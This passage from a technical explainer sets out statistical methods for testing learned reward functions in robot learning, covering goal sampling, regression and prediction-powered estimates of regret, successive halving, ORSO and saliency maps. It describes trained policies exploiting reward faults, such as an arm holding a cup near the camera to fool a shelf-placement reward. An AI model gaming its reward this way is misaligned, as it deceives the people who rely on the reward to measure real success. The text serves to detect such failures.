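2. Choose a sample of goals for training. Goals with low scores and unusual goals should be over-represented, because failures are more likely there. But every goal needs some chance of selection, since a reward can score well on recordings that don't show its faults.

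3. Freeze the reward and train new policies from scratch on the sampled goals. If a true reward is available, the tester should train on it too, as a control. The tester should also decide in advance which policy to judge, because performance can rise and fall during training. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some software libraries return the last policy, while others return the one with the best results on recent training episodes or on separate test episodes. Choosing the policy with the highest true reward would hide late over-optimisation.

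4. Label what the trained policies do, using information that the reward function lacks, such as a second camera. These labels show how much regret, or how many failures, each sampled goal produces.

5. Recompute the reward's accuracy on this new behaviour. If it ranked 92% of pairs correctly in the original recordings but only 60% in the trained policy's attempts, the policy may have found a fault. Part of the drop may be harmless, because a trained policy's attempts are more alike and harder to rank. The more worrying sign is failures with high scores. The tester can then score those failures against related goals. For example, an arm that holds the cup near the camera may fool the reward for "put the cup on the top shelf" as well.

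6. Compare the results goal by goal. If regret is high on a goal but the reward scores the new behaviour accurately, the optimiser may be at fault, which the learned and true returns can help to confirm. If the tester repairs the reward using the new labels, the next round needs new goals, because the repaired reward has already learned from the old ones.

With 36 goals and three seeds, this takes 108 training runs per reward function instead of 600.

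### Estimating the average over all goals

The simplest estimate of the average regret is the average over the trained goals, but it doesn't use the scores for the other goals. Survey statisticians have a method for using them, which the textbook chapter *Two-phase random sampling* calls two-phase or double sampling. They take an easy measurement on a large sample and a harder one on a random part of it. Here the easy measurement is the reward's accuracy on a goal, x, and the harder one is the regret after training, y.

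The tester fits a straight line with slope b to the n trained goals and uses it to correct their average:

Average regret ≈ ȳₙ + b(x̄_N − x̄ₙ)

Suppose the 36 goals with trained policies have an average regret of 0.20 and an average accuracy of 80%, while the average accuracy over all 200 goals is 85%. If the slope of regret against accuracy is −1, each extra percentage point of accuracy goes with 0.01 less regret, so the estimated average regret over all 200 goals is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The correction of 0.05 allows for the sample happening to contain harder goals than usual.

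*Prediction-powered inference*, a closely related method from machine learning, averages the predicted regret over all N goals and adds the average prediction error on the n trained goals. Adding this error removes any overall bias in the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight on the predictions. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that choosing this weight from the data gives the regression estimate that survey statisticians already used. According to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), researchers in survey sampling, causal inference and machine learning developed the same idea independently.

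Let σ be the standard deviation of regret across goals and ρ the correlation between score and regret. The variance of the estimate is approximately

σ²[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

The first term comes from the part of regret that the scores can't explain, which the tester can measure only on the n trained goals. The second comes from the part they do explain, which the tester can average over all N goals. The formula treats the N goals as a sample from a larger family. If the 200 goals are the complete list, the second term disappears and the first is multiplied by 1 − n/N.

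When N is very large, using the scores reduces the number of training runs needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). The table uses σ = 0.3, so reaching a standard error of 0.05 without the scores requires training on 36 goals.

| Correlation, ignoring its sign | Reduction factor | Goals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.04 | 35 |
| 0.40 | 1.2 | 31 |
| 0.60 | 1.6 | 24 |
| 0.83 | 3.2 | 12 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb, that the share of samples saved is about ρ². It also reports that results departed noticeably from its formulas with fewer than 20 labelled samples, so the last row is somewhat optimistic.

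With few trained goals, using the scores can make the estimate worse, because the tester also has to estimate the slope. Mani and colleagues proved that for normally distributed data the scores help only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trained goals. With eight trained goals the threshold is 0.41, so using the scores at a correlation of 0.40 would make the estimate slightly worse. With 36 trained goals the threshold is 0.17.

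The usual confidence intervals can also be too narrow because they don't account for error in estimating the slope. In a test by Mani and colleagues with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. The remedy is to estimate the slope on one half of the labelled data, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This raises the threshold for normally distributed data to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.25 for 36 goals.

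Rare failures are especially hard to predict well enough. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) considers yes-or-no outcomes without an adjustable weight. In that case, if 10% of goals fail, the predictions help only if they are wrong on fewer than about 9.5% of goals, while predicting that no goal will fail is wrong on 10%.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied the same statistics to finished robot policies, supplementing 60 real trials with simulated ones, which are easier to run. When the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. The reduction was over 20% at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none at −0.05. By the formula, the first two reductions would be about 50% and 35%. They were probably smaller because the method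 used confidence intervals that are valid for small samples from any distribution, and because it gave the simulations a fixed weight.

### The correlation has to be across goals

The ρ in these formulas is the correlation across goals for one reward function. Most published correlations are instead across different reward functions. The 0.83 for RoboReward comes from saved copies of a reward model, and the 0.40 in *The Right Kind of Wrong* comes from a mixture of five reward models and three tasks.

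The two kinds of correlation can differ because some goals can be learned with a less accurate reward than others. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, for example, policies trained to lift a lid succeeded at least 70% of the time with all five reward models, which was far from true for stacking cups. Accuracy can then be a poor guide to which goals have high regret, even if a more accurate reward for either goal led to a better policy.

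The tester therefore has to measure ρ on the trained goals, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the measured correlation over 36 goals is 0.40, the 95% interval for ρ runs from 0.08 to 0.64. The scores could then be saving anywhere from less than 1% to about 41% of the training runs.

Variation between seeds also weakens the correlation. Suppose regret has a standard deviation of 0.3 across goals and 0.2 across seeds for the same goal. With one seed per goal, a correlation of 0.83 falls to 0.69, and the reduction factor falls from 3.2 to 1.9.

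### Uneven sampling and the worst goal

Suppose 40 of the 200 goals are suspicious, because they have low scores or are unusual, and the other 160 are ordinary. The tester trains on 20 suspicious goals and 16 ordinary ones. If the average regret is 0.40 for the suspicious goals and 0.10 for the ordinary ones, the plain average over the 36 trained goals is 0.27. This overestimates the average for all 200 goals, because more than half of the trained goals are suspicious, compared with a fifth of the full list.

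To correct this, the tester divides each result by the goal's chance of selection, p. This was 1 in 2 for suspicious goals and 1 in 10 for ordinary ones, so their results get weights of 2 and 10. The weighted average is (20 × 2 × 0.40 + 16 × 10 × 0.10)/200 = 0.16. When the tester also has a predicted regret f for every goal, the weights apply to the prediction errors:

Average regret ≈ (1/N) × [sum of f over all goals + sum of (y − f)/p over trained goals]

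The formula fails if some goals had no chance of being selected. Very small chances also cause problems because a single result can then dominate the estimate. An ordinary goal with a weight of 10 and a regret of 1 adds 0.05 to the average.

Uneven sampling makes failures easier to find if the scores help predict them. Suppose four goals fail. An even sample of 36 goals misses all four 45% of the time. The uneven sample misses all four only 10% of the time if three of them are in the suspicious group, but 65% of the time if all four look ordinary.

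The regression estimate describes only the average over goals, so it doesn't solve this problem. With σ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.83, predictions for individual goals have a typical error of 0.17, however many goals the tester trains on. The goals with the worst faults may also be those with misleadingly high accuracy scores. Using the scores to train on fewer goals makes it more likely that a failure goes unnoticed. For a failure that affects 2% of goals, cutting the sample from 36 goals to 12 raises the chance of missing it from 48% to 78%. A tester who cares about the worst goal should choose a sample size large enough to find such failures, even if a smaller one would estimate the average precisely enough.

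### Choosing among many reward functions

When there are many candidate reward functions, a tester can save more by ending unpromising training runs early. *Successive halving* trains every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, proposed it for choosing the settings of learning algorithms. With 16 reward functions and full runs of 15 hours, it could work like this:

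| Round | Rewards left | Extra hours each | Total hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

Every round takes 16 hours of computing, so the total is 64 hours, compared with 240 for training all 16 candidates to the end. The tester must compare the policies by true reward or human labels, since each learned reward has its own scale and faults. All candidates should also train on the same goals.

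The main risk is dropping a reward that starts slowly but would have led to the best policy. The altered reward in Shang and colleagues' five-output example is one such reward. Jamieson and Talwalkar show that a comparison is safe once each candidate's distance from its final result is less than half the gap between the two final results. If two rewards would eventually lead to success rates of 80% and 70%, each policy must be within 5 points of its final rate. The tester can't check this during training, because a policy that has stopped improving may start again later. Short runs can also make a reward look better than it is if a policy takes a long time to find the reward's faults.

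In *Timestep Weighting* (2026), successive halving was used to choose among training settings, not rewards, and used about half as much compute as trying all the candidates. The winners matched or beat a reference setting on most tasks, but on one robot task the method missed the best candidate. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, from many candidates with short first runs to a few candidates with long ones.

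*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more flexible method for selecting reward functions. It keeps a separate policy for each reward. At each step it chooses one reward, trains that reward's policy for about a hundredth of a full run, and measures the policy's true reward. The best-performing selection rule estimates how much regret each reward has built up during training and keeps these totals roughly equal. Bad rewards build up regret quickly, so they get little training time, but the rule can return to them later.

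Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on simulated control tasks with sets of 4, 8 or 16 rewards written by GPT-4. The total computing budget was enough for 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. At the largest budget, ORSO achieved 56% more true reward than training each candidate for the same length of time. It matched policies trained on experts' rewards with as little as one-eighth of the computing. Even simple rules, such as trying every reward briefly and then committing to the best, did much better than equal training. With 48 or 96 candidates on one task, the regret-balancing rule still found a good reward, while rules that committed early did not beat the expert's reward on average.

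ORSO doesn't remove the risk to rewards that start slowly. Zhang and colleagues proved a guarantee that allows the best reward to start slowly, but it assumes that no other reward is ahead of it after the same amount of training, so it doesn't cover a reward that starts behind another and overtakes it later. ORSO also needs a true reward to compare the policies. Where none exists, Zhang and colleagues suggest using a vision-language model or a reward learned from preferences, but that substitute would need testing too.

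Later work confirms that early rankings can mislead. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained policy, trained each copy briefly on a different reward and compared the results. The rankings became informative only once the policy had reached a level of skill that varied by task. In a cabinet-opening task, training entirely on the reward closest to the real task gave a final success measure of 0.022, averaged over eight seeds. Starting with an easier reward and then switching to that one gave 0.163, and switching later gave 0.089. A reward that fails when training starts from scratch may therefore be useful for a policy that already has some skill.

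Another way to save computation is to train policies on fewer candidate rewards. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) screens out redundant reward programs before training, partly by comparing their text and meaning. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) gives a language-model agent the full record of earlier training runs, including failures, so that it can propose better rewards. Each candidate still needed a full training run, but with the same number of candidates, the success rate on robot-hand tasks was 29.9% above the average of the older search methods.

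The winner of any such search tends to look better than it is, because it wins partly by luck. Its average regret should therefore be measured on goals not used in the search.

### Inspecting the reward function

Looking at how a reward function works can suggest which goals and environments to test. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* combines saliency maps with altered images. A *saliency map* shows which parts of an image most affect the reward, either by calculating how the reward responds to small changes in each pixel or by blurring one region at a time. The map suggests what the reward function relies on. The researchers then alter the image to test whether the reward changes as expected.

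In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners of a small grid. The learned reward closely matched the true one, but a saliency map showed that it depended almost entirely on the image after each move. The true reward also depended on the image before the move, which showed where the goal was. The researchers suspected that the learned reward depended only on whether a goal block was visible, since the agent hides the block by standing on it. Tests on altered images supported this. Removing the block gave a reward close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing, and adding a second block gave a reward close to 0 although the agent had reached the first.

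Yet policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a grid with two goals. The faulty rule still gave slightly more reward for covering a block than for leaving both visible. Saliency maps show what changes a reward's output, but many of those changes don't affect the best policy.

The video game Seaquest gave a similar result. The learned reward relied on the score display, and its output became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. With the display present, a policy trained on the learned reward earned 41% as much as one trained on the true reward, and with the display removed, it earned 58% as much. Both policies earned less without the display, so here too the learned reward's results need to be compared with the true reward's.

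A tester can use these techniques to choose extra cases for training. If the reward for putting a cup on a shelf depends mainly on the gripper's position, the tester can edit the cup out of the image and see whether the score stays high. If it does, goals that require the same arm movement with different objects belong in the sample. In the grid experiment, the researchers suggested adding an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go to that object and earn no true reward. A tester who only watched the policies in the original grids would have had no reason to try this.
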